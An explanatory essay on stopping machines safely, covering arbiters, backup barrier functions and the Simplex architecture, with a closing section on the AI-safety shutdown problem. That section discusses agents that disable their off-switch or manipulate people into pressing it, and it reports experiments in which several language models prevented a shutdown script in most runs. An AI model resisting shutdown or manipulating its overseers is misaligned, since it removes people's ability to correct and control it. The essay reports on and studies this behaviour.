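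One of Lamport's examples is a driver at a railway crossing without a gate. The car crosses before the train if it arrives early enough and waits if it arrives late enough. By continuity, for some range of arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train comes. In another example, a driver must pass a tree in the middle of the road on the left or the right. At full speed, this driver has the same problem as the continuous driving policies. A driver who can brake can always avoid the tree, but may stay stopped in front of it for a long time.

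Lamport points out that adding a rule such as "if in doubt, shut down" only moves the problem, because the mechanism must then decide whether it is in doubt. Random noise doesn't remove the problem either. Vibration makes it impossible to deliberately balance a ball on a knife edge, but if a ball lands near the edge, vibration is as likely to keep it there as to knock it off.

In a computer, a keyboard or sensor can set a flag at any moment, and the processor must decide before its next instruction whether the flag is set. The device that makes this decision is called an arbiter. If the processor reads the flag while it is changing, the circuit may produce 2.5 volts, where 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes". Some parts of the computer may then read this as "no" and others as "yes". Lamport thinks that some early systems probably failed this way once or twice a week.

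In practice, engineers solved the problem by giving the arbiter more time. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the arbiter is still undecided falls exponentially with time, as does the share of starting points still undecided under dx/dt = x − x³. For example, if this chance falls by a factor of 2.7 every tenth of a nanosecond, waiting 5 nanoseconds reduces it by a factor of more than 10²¹. The remaining risk is then much smaller than the risk from other faults.

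A vehicle can't always wait to decide, because a decision may take seconds rather than nanoseconds and the vehicle may be moving towards an obstacle in the meantime. If it can brake to a safe stop before deciding, a slow decision delays it without making it less safe.

### An external stop signal

An operator's stop button avoids the problem of the two basins because the machine's state no longer determines where it should end up. The controller stores a variable q, which is either "run" or "stop", and uses a different control law for each value. Since q jumps when the operator presses the button, the controller is hybrid even if each law is continuous.

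Each mode has to meet its own condition:

- In run mode, the machine must stay within the set of states from which the stop mode works.
- In stop mode, the machine must stay safe and reach a resting state from everywhere in that set.

The button therefore doesn't allow a robot with one dock and a continuous stopping law to patrol all the way around the pillar.

The stop mode must also keep control after the button is pressed. If it returned control once the machine was clear of danger, the machine would resume its task. The run mode must allow for the delay between the press and the response. At 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2 metres to the stopping distance. The button needs an arbiter because the operator can press it at any moment in the processor's cycle. This form of Buridan's problem is easy to manage, because the arbiter can be given a few extra clock cycles to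 settle.

### Backup controllers

Backup control barrier functions are one way to meet the condition on the run mode. The designer starts with a backup law and a small backup set in which that law can keep the machine safe forever. For the braking vehicle, the backup law is full braking and the backup set is all states with v = 0. The filter allows only states from which the backup law would bring the machine to the backup set within time T without leaving the safe set.

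If φ(t, x) is the state that the backup law reaches from x after time t, the corresponding barrier function is

h(x) = the smaller of min h_safe(φ(t, x)) over 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and h_backup(φ(T, x)),

where h_safe and h_backup are non-negative exactly on the safe set and the backup set. The filter predicts the backup trajectory at each step and applies the usual barrier inequality to h.

Chen and colleagues show that the machine can always stay within the set of allowed states, because after it has followed the backup law for a while, the rest of its path is still safe and ends in the backup set. Under mild assumptions, the backup action always satisfies the filter's constraints, so the optimisation problem always has a solution, even with limited braking force.

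The filter keeps the backup plan available but doesn't normally carry it out. When the operator presses the shutdown button, the controller can hand over to the backup law. If the backup set consists of resting states, the machine then comes to rest within time T.

How widely this result applies depends on the shape of the backup set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) notes that designers can often build this set around a single equilibrium, as a region where a simple control law is known to work. Such a region has no holes, so by the loop argument the set of states allowed under a smooth backup law can't surround the pillar, however large T is.

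*Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (Uzun and Daş, 2026) describes a controller that enlarges the machine's set of allowed states during operation. The controller stores chains of balls along earlier backup trajectories, and each chain ends in the backup set. A new prediction only has to reach a stored ball, because the same backup law then carries the machine along the chain. In a quadrotor simulation, the method completes the task with a shorter prediction time than the standard filter. The machine may now need longer than T to reach the backup set, but it still gets there under one smooth law. The enlarged set therefore can't surround the pillar either, unless the backup set does.

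Using all resting states as the backup set removes this limit. If the robot must return to one dock, the designer can instead use the two-mode controller with hysteresis as the stopping law, which works from every safe position.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture (Crenshaw 2008, citing Sha 2001) is a filter with a monitor and a fallback. It switches from an unverified high-performance controller to a simple one that is known to be safe, rather than correcting individual actions. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

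The monitor relies on a set of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can keep the machine safe forever. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to shrink this set by the distance the state can move in one time step, and to switch to the safe controller when the machine leaves the smaller set. For a robot that moves at up to 1 metre per second and checks its position every 0.1 seconds, the set shrinks by 10 centimetres.

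*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of a path along a pavement. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally drives the robot. The monitor predicts the state one step ahead and switches to a conventional path-following controller if the predicted state is outside that controller's safe region. The conventional controller then stays active for a minimum time to prevent chattering. The paper also requires the safe region to be convex, which rules out holes.

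A safe controller and its monitor are not automatically suitable for shutdown. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the safe controller keeps following the path, and the monitor later returns control to the learned policy, which the paper treats as necessary for completing the mission. After a stop signal, the monitor must instead prevent that return, and the safe controller must bring the system to rest.

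### Would an agent allow itself to be shut down?

In AI safety, "the shutdown problem" usually refers to a different problem, that of agents that could interfere with their own off-switch and might have a reason to. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) study an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome fulfils the agent's goals. The programmers want the agent to shut down when they press a button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press.

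Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if nobody presses its shutdown button and 4 if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down. If the chance of a press is one half, the agent expects 7. If disabling the button reduces its utility by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, so it disables the button. If the programmers raise the reward for shutdown from 4 to 20, the agent expects 15 if it does nothing but 20 if it makes someone press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the utility the agent expects from continuing to run changes.

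Soares and colleagues examine a correction that always gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, and find that it creates other problems. The agent won't give up any utility to ensure that machines it builds also obey the button. It can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. For instance, if a coin toss will give it 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, its expected corrected utility is 10.

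In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves related theorems for a wider class of agents. Under some assumptions that seem harmless, an agent tries to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button, depending on which outcome it prefers. More patient agents sacrifice more early on to influence the button later. One of the assumptions is completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley suggests training agents that violate this assumption, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies the shutdown problem with incomplete preferences. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, and argue that the resulting incentive to manipulate people is not a serious problem.

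Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show that shutdown is difficult when it matters most. A human request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take this into account. Thorstad also discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained in 2026 to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In small grid worlds, these agents learn to collect coins efficiently whatever the length of the run. But they choose the length at random, even when a longer run would let them collect far more, which Thorstad considers a large sacrifice for safety.

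The theorems about continuous laws describe the motion that a given law produces, so topology doesn't solve the incentive problem, which concerns the actions an agent chooses. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. A stopping law that works from every state ensures that the shutdown follows the decision, but an agent may still disable the button or persuade people not to press it.

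Topology does not make the incentive problem worse either. The model of Soares and colleagues has three time steps and finitely many actions, so continuity plays no role in it. Experiments with language models also show that the two problems are separate, since stopping a program involves no momentum and no obstacle to steer around. Thorstad describes a test in which a script would shut the model down partway through a list of mathematics problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, prevented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, the resistance disappeared in the three models tested once the instructions explained how to comply.

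The two problems do overlap in the definition of shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the stop signal comes while it is running heavy machinery on a building site. Halting everything at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling unfinished work could keep parts of the agent active for days. For each machine, the designer has to specify the safe resting states and a control law for reaching them, and restrict the agent to states from which that law works. A crane, for example, should lift a load only where the control law could still lower it safely.
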